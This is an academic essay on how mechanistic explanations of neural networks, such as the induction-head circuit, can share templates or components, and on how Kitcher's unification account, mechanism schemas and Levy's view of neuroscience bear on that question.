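# Shared templates and shared components in the unification of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

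## What it means for two mechanistic explanations to share a template or a component

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible and working out how they interact. Training produces these parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on its data. Because nobody designs the parts individually, researchers have to discover what procedure the weights carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places this work in a tradition that philosophers of science know from biology and neuroscience. In that tradition, a mechanistic explanation identifies entities and activities and shows how their organisation produces some phenomenon.

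Most of these explanations cover one behaviour of one network. Several of them might be brought under one account in two different ways, by sharing a template, or design, or by sharing a component. For example, two houses share a template if each has a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off, even if they have no parts in common. When a single boiler heats both the radiators and the bathwater of one house, the radiators and the bath share a component.

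### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its first step is to turn each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector, one layer after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the total after layer $L$ is roughly

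$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention modules and MLP blocks. Since the outputs simply add up, a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

An attention module consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position that might supply it, and the better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position. It also computes a value at each position, which is the information to be moved. At position $i$ the head adds to the residual stream

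$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two of the head's weight matrices. Where a head attends is therefore a separate matter from what it moves, a point that Elhage and colleagues use throughout their analysis.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block acts on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the function's outputs by a second matrix. Those outputs are the activations of the block's neurons. Broadly, attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks transform it and retrieve stored facts.

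Heads and neurons do not always have one recognisable function. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations, often a direction in activation space, that corresponds to one concept and affects the behaviour connected with that concept. A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that jointly produce some behaviour. Bereska and Gavves build circuits out of features and the weights between them, whereas Barez and colleagues also admit heads and whole MLP blocks. The word "component" covers any of these parts that a researcher can single out and intervene on.

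### Ablation and activation patching

Intervention matters because a component can be active during a task without contributing to it. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and checks which behaviours get worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in a study of 34 transformers. However, a behaviour can survive the removal of a component that produced it, because a second component may do the same work or take it over once the first is gone.

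Activation patching tests what information a component carries. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, then copies the component's activity from one run into the other. For example, one prompt might ask for the country of Paris and the other for the country of Rome. If copying a single head's activity from the Rome run into the Paris run changes the answer from "France" to "Italy", that head was carrying information about the city. Path patching is a more selective version that copies only what one component passes to another, so it tests the connection between them.

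### The induction head

The induction head is a mechanism simple enough to follow from beginning to end. Elhage and colleagues found and named it in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. It continues repeated patterns. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the induction head raises the logit of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

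Two heads in different layers do this together. At B's position, the earlier head attends to the previous token, A, and adds information about it to the residual stream. That position then holds both B's identity and a record that A came before it. When A appears again, the later head computes a query from it that matches a key computed from this record. The later head therefore attends to B's position and copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B a more likely continuation.

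*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) puts the same steps in symbols. If $w_E(a)$ is the vector for token $a$, the earlier head writes

$$w_1(a) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a)$$

at the position after $a$. The later head attends by matching the current token against these remapped vectors, and it turns the vector $w_E(b)$ that it finds at the attended position into $w_U(b)$, the direction that raises the logit of $b$. A single layer would not be enough. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have no information in common until an earlier layer has put some there.

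The procedure works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. Olsson and colleagues give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of common phrases doesn't help. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). When they knocked out these heads in small models, the models lost much of their in-context learning, meaning their ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational.

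The template for this mechanism has two roles in a fixed order. A previous-token head labels each position with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer uses these labels to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. The template does not specify which layers the heads are in, how many heads fill each role, or which directions in the residual stream hold the labels.

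An instance fills in those blanks for a particular network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John's name occurs twice, so an induction head at the second occurrence should attend to the word after the first occurrence. The paper applied path patching to the induction heads' keys at that word and found two main heads on which they depend, head 11 of layer 4 (written 4.11) and head 2 of layer 2 (2.2). Both attend primarily to the previous token. One of the induction heads, in a later layer, is 6.9. The paper also tested whether earlier heads shape the induction heads' queries instead, and found no significant effect.

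A description of a circuit can fit the template and still get the instance wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of this circuit by GPT-5, a much later OpenAI model. The description places previous-token heads early in the network and induction heads, 5.8 and 6.9, later, as the template requires. But its examples of previous-token heads are in layer 0 and include neither 4.11 nor 2.2. That answer is consistent with the template, so only experiments on GPT-2 small can provide evidence against it.

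### Sharing a template and sharing a component

Two mechanistic explanations share a template when the same abstract description of roles and their order is true of both mechanisms. They share a component when the same part is used in both mechanisms.

Two networks can behave similarly without sharing a template or a component. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the algorithm a system runs and its physical implementation. They separate explanations that only yield the same outputs as a model from those whose intermediate steps match the model's. A template is a claim about the algorithm, so its intermediate steps have to match those of every network to which a researcher applies it.

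Whether two explanations share a component depends largely on what is being compared. If one network performs two tasks, both can use literally the same component, such as head 6.9, and a researcher can ablate it and see whether both behaviours are impaired. But two tasks might use the same head and different features within its output, in which case they share a head but no features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. They point to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features and yield more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's choices. Anyone who claims that two explanations share a component therefore has to say what counts as a component.

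Two different networks cannot literally share a component, so researchers have to match components by some criterion. A head's number can't be that criterion, because the heads of a layer add their outputs together, and swapping the third head with the seventh, including their weights, wouldn't change what the network computes. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would also leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

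Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five criteria that might take the place of identity:

- function: the components do the same thing;
- position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
- development: they form at the same point in training;
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configuration: they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations.

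Two networks can match by one criterion but not by another. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using nine training runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in their random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. In nearly every run, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance in its strength. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly found that Pythia-14M's ability to handle ambiguous words developed in much the same way across seeds, while the layer containing the key heads varied. The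 heads therefore correspond well in how they develop, but often not in position. Trott measured only where his heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions, so their functional match is still only presumed.

A functional criterion also needs a cut-off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it gives more than 0.3 of its attention on average to the correct earlier token. By that count, at one sequence length, ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with a separate, purpose-built copying head had 4. The number of components that fill one role in a template can therefore differ between networks, and it would also change with the threshold.

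### Four combinations

Since the two kinds of sharing are independent, there are four possible cases.

Two explanations can share both a template and components. Olsson and colleagues observed that heads that copy literal repetitions also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier pair of tokens only resembles the present one. If the heads use the same two-step procedure in both cases, a single network is using one template and one set of heads for exact and approximate repetition.

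Two mechanisms can share a template without sharing any components. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes two sets of induction heads inside the same model. Token-level heads copy one token at a time. Concept-level heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy each word as a unit, which lets them contribute to translation. With the token-level heads ablated, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word, so the concept-level route evidently kept working without them. The two routes fit one template only if it doesn't specify the unit that the heads copy. A template written for single tokens would exclude the concept-level heads.

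Two explanations can also share a component without sharing a template. Recognizing cats and recognizing cars may both depend on the neuron that responds to both, but that alone gives no reason to think that the two follow the same steps. GPT-2 small provides a less clear example. When an induction head continues a repeated random sequence, it raises the logit of the token that it attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads instead affect the answer through two further groups of heads, one that steers attention away from the repeated name and one that copies the remaining name into the answer. The complete circuits follow different templates, but both contain the same pair of roles and some of the same heads. Whether they share only components or also a template depends on how much of the circuit the template is meant to cover.

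Finally, two networks can do similar things without sharing a template or a component. A one-layer transformer cannot contain an induction head, yet Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such models devote much of their capacity to copying. Some attend from the fragment "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph", using stored statistics about which tokens go together. A two-layer network with an induction head can also repeat a name from earlier in the text, but its procedure would work equally well for a name that did not appear in its training data. The two networks might be hard to tell apart on familiar text, but they behave differently on random tokens, where the stored statistics are useless.

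### What carries over to the next network

The distinction matters most to a researcher who has explained one network and turns to another. If the two share a template, the researcher knows which roles to look for and which tests would reveal them, but still has to find the parts. The list "4.11, 2.2, 6.9" doesn't help find them in a different network. If components also match by a further criterion, such as depth or time of formation, the researcher can narrow the search. An edit to particular weights transfers only if the match is very close, and Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

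When two tasks in a single network share a component, an edit made for one is liable to disturb the other. The edit may leave the other unaffected if the tasks share only a template, as when ablating the token-level induction heads left paraphrasing intact.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon map the circuits of each new network from scratch, so nothing needs to carry over from one network to another. Trott replies that we would still need to explain how the circuits in a large collection resemble one another and where they differ. This seems right, though it involves conceding that much of the practical value of transfer would disappear if mapping became reliable and took few resources.

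### Weak and strong universality

Researchers usually discuss transfer between networks as universality, and Bereska and Gavves distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version holds that certain underlying principles govern how networks learn to solve a task and that networks generally arrive at analogous solutions, but that the features and circuits implementing them can vary with the random seed, the architecture and other settings. The strong version holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks and data. Barez and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between convergence on algorithms or recurring computational patterns (weak) and convergence of the internal representations themselves (strong). In their surveys, both groups find better support for the weak version.

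Weak universality corresponds only loosely to the claim that networks share templates, and strong universality only loosely to the claim that they share components. Universality concerns many independently trained networks, so it has no bearing on whether one network reuses a head for two tasks. The "underlying principles" in weak universality may also be much vaguer than a template, because two networks could follow the same principle, such as exploiting repetition in the text, and have no roles in common. Strong universality requires more than shared components, because a circuit includes connections as well as parts. Two networks with the same circuit would normally share a template too, but sharing a single component doesn't imply sharing a template.

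Some mechanisms fall between weak and strong universality. On Trott's reading of the literature, induction heads satisfy four of his five criteria: they meet the same functional definition in models of various sizes, form along similar trajectories in training, stand in the same relation to previous-token heads, and tend to appear at similar relative depths. This is closer agreement than weak universality requires, but it falls short of strong universality because networks whose induction heads tend to appear at similar depths can still differ in the layers, the number of heads and the representations involved.

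## Kitcher's argument patterns and the dispute over whether neural networks can be unified

If induction heads turn up in many networks, a researcher can describe them all with one template. This template may or may not explain something that separate descriptions of each network would leave out. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gave a reason to think that it might. He proposed in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that to explain is to unify, and developed the idea in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). On his account, science improves our understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning. His examples come from physics, chemistry and biology. In 2022, other philosophers applied the account to neural networks and disagreed about the result.

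### Argument patterns

Kitcher treats an explanation as a derivation, a sequence of statements that shows how a conclusion follows from premises. Many derivations can follow one pattern, and he defines a pattern by starting from an ordinary sentence and removing some of its content. One such sentence is "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia", where "homozygous" means having two copies of the same version of a gene. Replacing the specific terms with dummy letters gives a schematic sentence, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and of a trait for P. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a classification identifies which of them are premises, which follow from others, and by what rules.

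An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions, and a classification. A derivation is an instance of the pattern if it has the same number of steps, fills every blank as the instructions allow, and has the inferential structure that the classification describes.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, illustrates this with Newtonian mechanics. A simplified pattern for falling and orbiting bodies might go as follows:

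1. A body of mass $m$ is at distance $r$ from the centre of a body of mass $M$, and no other force on it matters.
2. The gravitational force on it is $F = GMm/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant.
3. A force $F$ gives a mass $m$ the acceleration $a = F/m$.
4. So the body accelerates towards the other at $a = GM/r^2$.

The filling instructions allow only masses for $m$ and $M$ and only a distance for $r$. The classification marks the first three steps as premises and the fourth as following from them by algebra. Filling in the Earth's mass and radius gives the acceleration of a falling apple, 9.8 m/s². The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so the same pattern gives it an acceleration of 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 m/s², which keeps it in orbit. The two derivations differ only in the numbers. Prasetya points out that Newton's laws also cover projectiles and the tides.

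### How Kitcher measures unification

For Kitcher, a derivation counts as an explanation because it belongs to the explanatory store, the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists accept at a given time. He therefore assesses explanations together rather than one at a time. The unifying power of a set increases with the range of conclusions it yields and the stringency of its patterns, and decreases with the number of patterns it uses.

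Stringency is how tightly a pattern restricts its instances. Without this measure, unification would be too easy, because a pattern like "P; if P then Q; so Q" covers an enormous range of conclusions though its instances need share only their logical form. At the other extreme, a pattern can be so strict that only one derivation fits it. Kitcher has no numerical scale for stringency, but he describes two ways one pattern can be more stringent than another. It may allow only some of the substitutions the other allows, or it may spell out intermediate steps that the other leaves open, and so exclude derivations the other would admit.

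Kitcher also has no formula for weighing the measures against each other. He accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which set of derivations is best. He hopes that whenever two sets have different strengths, a third will combine those strengths, but says he doesn't know whether this is true.

An example shows why membership in the best set matters. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. We can derive that it would dissolve from the fact that all hexed salt dissolves in water, but the hex does not explain why it did. Kitcher argues that the ordinary chemical pattern already covers both hexed and unhexed salt. A store with the hexing pattern instead would cover fewer cases, and a store with both would have a pattern it didn't need. Kitcher also rules out combining the two into a pattern about salt that is "either hexed, or unhexed and made of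 sodium chloride", by requiring that patterns use only predicates that scientists already accept as a basis for generalizing from observed cases to new ones.

### The exchange over neural networks

The dispute began with *What is Interpretability?* (2021) by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, which does not discuss Kitcher. It defends what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that complexity never stops something from being an explanation. They considered four philosophical accounts, on which explaining something means deducing it from laws, inferring it from statistical laws, tracing the causal processes behind it, or describing the mechanism that produces it. None of these accounts limits how complicated an explanation may be.

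Their example was a neural network that Lehman and colleagues built to rate the density of breast tissue in medical images. One can deduce its rating of an image from the input values, the weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The deduction is extremely long but still valid. The three philosophers accept that nobody may be able to understand it, because they think understanding depends partly on the person receiving the explanation.

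Prasetya agrees about those four accounts but argues that Kitcher's gives a different answer. The classifier does well on stringency, since the blanks for its input may hold only numbers that correspond to pixels. It does badly on range because it classifies only breast tissue. It also does badly on economy, because Prasetya counts the information about each weight as a separate schematic premise, and a network with 17 convolutional layers has a huge number of weights. He concludes that the classifier, like AI systems in general, gives no unifying explanations. He dismisses the objection that a critic could join all the weights into one long statement and count it as a single premise, calling this gerrymandering.

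Kitcher, however, counts patterns rather than premises, and a single pattern can have any number of premises. One could write the classifier's whole computation as one pattern in which each layer combines its input with its weights, applies a fixed function and passes on the result. If the weights are also left blank, this pattern fits every network with the same architecture, much as Newton's fits every pair of masses. But it is then hardly stringent, because a large network can compute almost anything if its weights are free to vary. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, cites a demonstration that modern networks can learn random labels without error. Prasetya's complaint therefore still applies in a different form, because the pattern covers only one network if it specifies the weights and gives us very little information about any network if it leaves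 them open.

In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer Prasetya in two ways. They first distinguish being an explanation from being a good or satisfying one. A derivation that runs through millions of weights may belong to a set that unifies less than the best available one, but they hold that this set still unifies to some extent, so the derivation is still an explanation.

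This is a doubtful reading of Kitcher. He requires an explanation to belong to the best unifying set, and if a worse set were enough, the derivation about hexed salt would count as an explanation too. But Prasetya can't press the point very hard, because he says himself that explanation comes in degrees on Kitcher's account. The two cases also differ, because chemistry has a better derivation of the salt's dissolving, while neither side offers a shorter derivation of the classifier's ratings. Removing the long derivation from the store would mean one fewer pattern but also fewer conclusions, and Kitcher did not settle how to weigh the two.

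Their second answer is that unification is a property of theories, so we should look for it in research on neural networks generally. They give the example of gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. Researchers can use it as an argument pattern in analysing many systems. Similarly, ResNet-18, the architecture of the breast-density classifier, can also sort ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories, and researchers can approximate many networks with decision trees.

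These methods apply widely, but it is less clear that they explain what Prasetya wanted explained. Gradient descent helps explain how a network got its weights, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the trained network gets from an image to the answer "dense". It also produces both networks that memorize their data and networks that find a general rule. A shared architecture has a similar limitation. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that the spread of transformers had not yet unified explanations in this sense. At the time, theorists could not fully describe which functions even a simple multi-layer network tends to learn under a common form of gradient descent.

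### Whether a circuit template could supply the smaller set of principles

Prasetya allows one exception: his verdict holds "unless there is a smaller set of principles" from which all of the network's weights can be derived. The training procedure comes closest to meeting this condition literally, because the initial weights, the data and the update rule together largely determine the final weights. But those premises include the entire training set, which is not a small set of principles.

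A circuit template doesn't yield the weights either. The equations for the induction head in *Birth of a Transformer* constrain what certain products of weight matrices do to token vectors, and many different matrices satisfy them. This may not matter, because Kitcher requires derivations of the phenomena, and the phenomenon here is what the network does. The weights are only one possible source of premises for such a derivation, so Prasetya's condition is stricter than it needs to be.

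Neither side of the dispute discusses circuit templates. Applying Kitcher's measures to one is therefore an extension of their arguments, and not a position that any of them holds. The induction template might look like this as an argument pattern:

1. In network N, heads H attend from each position to the previous one and add a label for the token they find there.
2. In a later layer of N, heads G attend from the current token to positions whose label matches it.
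3. Heads G raise the logit of the token at the position they attend to.
4. In text T, token A occurs, token B follows it, and A later occurs again.
5. So at the second A, heads G raise N's logit for B.

The filling instructions require a particular network for N, heads in that network for H and G, and a particular text and tokens for the remaining letters. The first four steps are premises, and the fifth follows from them.

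This pattern applies to any text with a repeated token and to every network that has the two kinds of heads, from the small attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues to GPT-2 small. But it covers a much less varied set of phenomena than Newton's laws do, because its only conclusions are that certain heads make a certain token more likely. It doesn't determine which token the network will predict, since other components also affect the logits. Explaining why GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary" requires further patterns for the heads that act on the induction heads' output.

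The template is much more economical than a list of weights, because a researcher who moves from one network to another uses the same pattern and changes only what fills the blanks. Researchers still have to run experiments on each network to establish the first three premises, just as astronomers have to measure the mass of each planet. Nobody knows how many other patterns it would take to cover the rest of what a language model does. If it took thousands, each about as narrow as this one, Prasetya's objection would apply to the templates as well.

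The pattern is also fairly stringent. It excludes one-layer models, even those that can repeat a name by using stored statistics. It is more stringent than a pattern that requires only that some heads together copy a repeated continuation, because it specifies the intermediate step. Restricting it to single tokens would make it more stringent still, but would reduce its range by excluding concept-level heads. Kitcher's account doesn't determine which version is better.

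Kitcher's measures count shared templates but do not, by themselves, count shared components. If two derivations both mention head 6.9 of GPT-2 small but follow different steps, they are instances of two patterns. Michael Friedman's older version of the unification account, proposed in 1974, holds that science gives understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. On that view, a single fact about what head 6.9 does could serve as a premise in both derivations, so we would have to accept one fact instead of two. Friedman's version therefore matches unity through shared components about as well as Kitcher's matches unity through shared templates, and both matches are fairly good.

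### Unity inside one network

Freeborn thinks both sides of the 2022 exchange made the mistake of expecting one answer for all neural networks. A network's internal model of its domain may be a patchwork of separate parts that each handle some of the inputs, or a single structure that handles all of them. Freeborn's conditionality thesis is that patchwork is the default, and that unity generally requires conditions that work against patchwork.

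The argument that patchworks are the default has three steps. First, patchworks are possible because a large network can fit its data in very many ways, including plain memorization. Second, training tends to find them first, because gradient descent makes small adjustments, and fitting each region of the data separately is easier than finding a rule that covers them all. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on texture or background when the shape of the object is what matters. Third, patchworks are stable because the basic training objective does not favor reorganizing a network that already gets every training example right.

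Freeborn identifies two conditions that can produce unity. One is sustained pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. The other is a domain with a simple regularity that the architecture can represent. The main example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, which first memorized its examples and much later began using one algorithm for every pair of numbers. Freeborn suggests, more tentatively, that how the network receives its inputs may also matter.

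For contrast, Freeborn cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that large language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics. This fits the thesis, but we can't tell from it which condition was responsible, because the two cases differ in training data, objective, size and the way they represent numbers. Weight decay alone is not enough, since developers routinely use it to train large language models too. Freeborn's explanation is that nothing in their training puts pressure on arithmetic in particular. That may be right, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because we would need an independent measure of the pressure on a given task. Freeborn describes the thesis as a tendency with exceptions, and as a framework for the dispute but not a resolution of it.

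The thesis is about unity within a network's own model of its domain, which is different from unity among our explanations of several networks. Two networks could each do all of their additions with one algorithm, with the two algorithms entirely different. Each network would be internally unified, but we would still need two patterns to explain them. Conversely, many networks could contain the same induction mechanism but have little other internal unity. One template would then unify part of our explanations of them. Part of Prasetya's worry, as Freeborn presents it, is that we may need a separate pattern for each trained model, and this could be true even if some models are internally unified.

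Unity within a network matters when one model performs many tasks. Fishman and Hancox-Li discuss a spectrum that Bommasani and colleagues described in a report on large general-purpose models. At one end, a model uses a limited number of mechanisms across all its tasks, so explaining how it performs one task helps explain how it performs others. At the other end, it is in effect many separate models, and researchers have to study each task separately. In 2022, Fishman and Hancox-Li considered it unclear where current models fell on this spectrum.

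### Whether explanation requires unification at all

All of this matters less if Kitcher was wrong about explanation. In the thesis *Explanation and determination*, which includes a revised version of a 2007 article, Gijsbers (2011) argues that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation.

One argument against sufficiency is that Kitcher's measures allow everything to explain itself. The conclusions of any good pattern can also be derived from a new pattern, "α, therefore α", whose filling instructions admit only those conclusions. The new pattern has the same range as the original, is at least as stringent, and is still just one pattern. Kitcher proposed a rule to exclude such cases, but Gijsbers shows that a small change to the pattern gets around it, and that the rule also excludes some legitimate explanations. A better solution is to count unexplained premises as well,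 since self-explanation never reduces their number.

The induction pattern could easily become circular in this way. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by prefix matching and copying. Deriving from this definition alone that the heads raise B's logit would do little more than repeat the definition. The pattern avoids this circularity because its first two steps describe how the heads find the right token, and researchers can test those steps separately.

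Unification also has trouble with the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, even though either can be calculated from the other. Kitcher argued that unification accounts for this difference. He said that we already explain the sizes of things by how they originated and developed, so a pattern based on shadows would either be redundant or cover fewer cases. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, objected that Kitcher's theory could not account for the asymmetry. Gijsbers makes a similar objection, using a pattern that derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes that led to it. Since the known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, this pattern would cover as much as Kitcher's and be just as economical, yet it would explain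 causes by their effects.

Gijsbers argues that explanation doesn't require unification, using the example of Max Planck's postulate of light quanta. The postulate explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, but it conflicted with the wave theory of light and broke many of the connections that physicists had established, so it made their knowledge less unified. Gijsbers still considers it a good explanation. On this view, unification makes us more willing to believe an explanation's premises but doesn't make them explanatory.

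A unificationist can reply that Gijsbers judges Planck's postulate too early. Kitcher defines a correct explanation as one that would remain in the explanatory store in the long run, as science develops under rational principles that include the search for unity. Light quanta later became part of quantum physics, which unified a great deal. As for the direction of explanation, Kitcher denies that there is a causal order independent of our attempts to systematize the world. He thinks our idea of what causes what derives from our best patterns of explanation. He would therefore reject the assumption that we can identify causes first and then fault the unificationist theory for failing to match them.

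This reply seems weaker for neural networks than for nature as a whole. Engineers wrote the program that runs the network, so researchers know in advance that earlier layers affect later ones within a single pass. They can also use path patching to test whether a previous-token head affects an induction head, without comparing the unifying power of argument patterns. There is also a strong case that explanation doesn't require unification here. If researchers found a circuit in one network and nothing like it anywhere else, their account of it would still explain that network's behaviour.

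One can reject Kitcher's claim that unification is what makes something an explanation and still use his measures to compare templates. Erasmus and Brunet come close to this position when they treat a less unifying derivation as a worse explanation. One then needs another account of what makes a template explanatory, and the philosopher Arnon Levy has proposed a causal one.

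## Mechanism schemas and network motifs in biology and neuroscience

Philosophers of biology already had a causal account of templates, which they call mechanism schemas. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism schema as "a truncated abstract description of a mechanism" whose blanks we can fill with known parts and activities. Levy's view of neuroscience also emphasizes causes. One of the patterns he relies on is the network motif, for which there is a statistical test and a body of evidence about where its instances came from.

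### Mechanism schemas

In a mechanism, as Machamer and colleagues define it, entities such as molecules and cells engage in activities such as binding, bending or opening, and so regularly produce some change from a starting condition to an end. The best-known schema is the central dogma of molecular biology:

$$\text{DNA} \rightarrow \text{RNA} \rightarrow \text{protein}$$

The first arrow stands for transcription, in which a cell copies a DNA sequence into RNA. The second stands for translation, in which the cell joins amino acids into a protein in the order the RNA sequence determines. The schema doesn't specify which DNA or protein is involved. A biologist who fills in a particular DNA sequence can predict the order of the amino acids.

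Machamer and colleagues distinguish how abstract a schema is from how widely it applies. The central dogma holds for most protein synthesis in most species. The schema RNA → protein, which some RNA viruses follow, is just as abstract but covers far fewer cases. Removing detail from a template therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fit more mechanisms.

They also distinguish a schema from a sketch, which still has gaps between its stages. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that included the energy source and the site in the cell, but no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson proposed such a step in 1954, suggesting that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid fitted into a particular kind of hole. His proposal shows that a schema can make a phenomenon intelligible without being true of it, since it would have explained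 the order but was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so its holes could hardly account for their different proteins.

Like Kitcher's argument patterns, schemas have blanks to fill in. But inference connects the steps of an argument pattern, whereas the steps of a schema are stages of a process, and each stage produces the next. For example, DNA and RNA bases pair in a fixed way, so we can infer either sequence from the other, but most cells only transcribe DNA into RNA. Retroviruses also make DNA from RNA, following the schema RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. An argument pattern that mentioned only base pairing would fit both cases, but the schemas distinguish them. Schemas also avoid the flagpole problem, because we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't produce the flagpole.

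*Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* (2022) objects that *Thinking about Mechanisms* conflates causal relations between particular things with relations between types of thing. The 2022 paper proposes that a mechanism is itself an abstraction, a directed graph that relates types of entity and types of activity. On this proposal, the template would be the mechanism, and what happens in a particular cell or network would be a causal chain that instantiates it.

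### Levy's flat view of unity

In their classical account of how science might become unified, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam hoped to reduce each science to the one below it, so that molecules would explain cells and atoms would explain molecules. Levy argues in *The unity of neuroscience* (2016) that this account relies on a strong notion of levels that has serious problems. Machamer and colleagues also criticize reduction, arguing that explanations need higher levels as well as lower ones because we can't properly understand what a sodium channel does without its role in nerve impulses and in signalling between neurons.

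Craver proposed a mosaic view, in which neuroscience becomes unified as different fields contribute to the description of the same mechanism, often at different levels. Research on protein synthesis shows how this can work outside neuroscience. Biochemists identified the energy source and the site, molecular biologists worked on how nucleic acids determine the order of the amino acids, and the eventual account needed both.

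Levy accepts that the mosaic view avoids the problems with levels but considers it too minimal. A neuroscience with one well-integrated account of spatial memory and another of smell could satisfy it even if the two accounts had nothing in common. Levy calls his view "flat" because it doesn't depend on levels. He argues that unity comes from identifying explanatory patterns that recur across many phenomena, and he draws his examples from network motifs, design principles and canonical neural computations.

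A canonical neural computation is an operation that circuits in many parts of the nervous system perform. In one example, divisive normalization, each neuron's response is its own input divided by the total input to a group of neurons. A simple version is

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j},$$

where $D_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, the sum runs over the group, and $\sigma$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. If $\sigma$ is small and every input doubles, the responses hardly change, so they represent the relative strengths of the inputs and not the absolute ones. Researchers have used this equation to describe both the visual cortex of mammals and the olfactory system of fruit flies. The neurons are different, and so may be the way they carry out the division.

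Levy develops his view using a causal conception of explanation, and uses this to distinguish it from Kitcher's. For Kitcher, a derivation explains because it belongs to the most unifying set. If explanations are causal, an account of a circuit explains its behaviour by describing what causes it, and a recurrent pattern unifies accounts that are already explanatory. Like a schema, such a pattern gets its direction from causes. It also has to match the causes at work, so two systems don't share a pattern merely because the same equation describes their outputs. For two systems to share normalization, the activity of the group has to reduce each neuron's response in both. This leaves open how much more of the causal process they must share, and a stricter requirement would leave fewer cases under one pattern.

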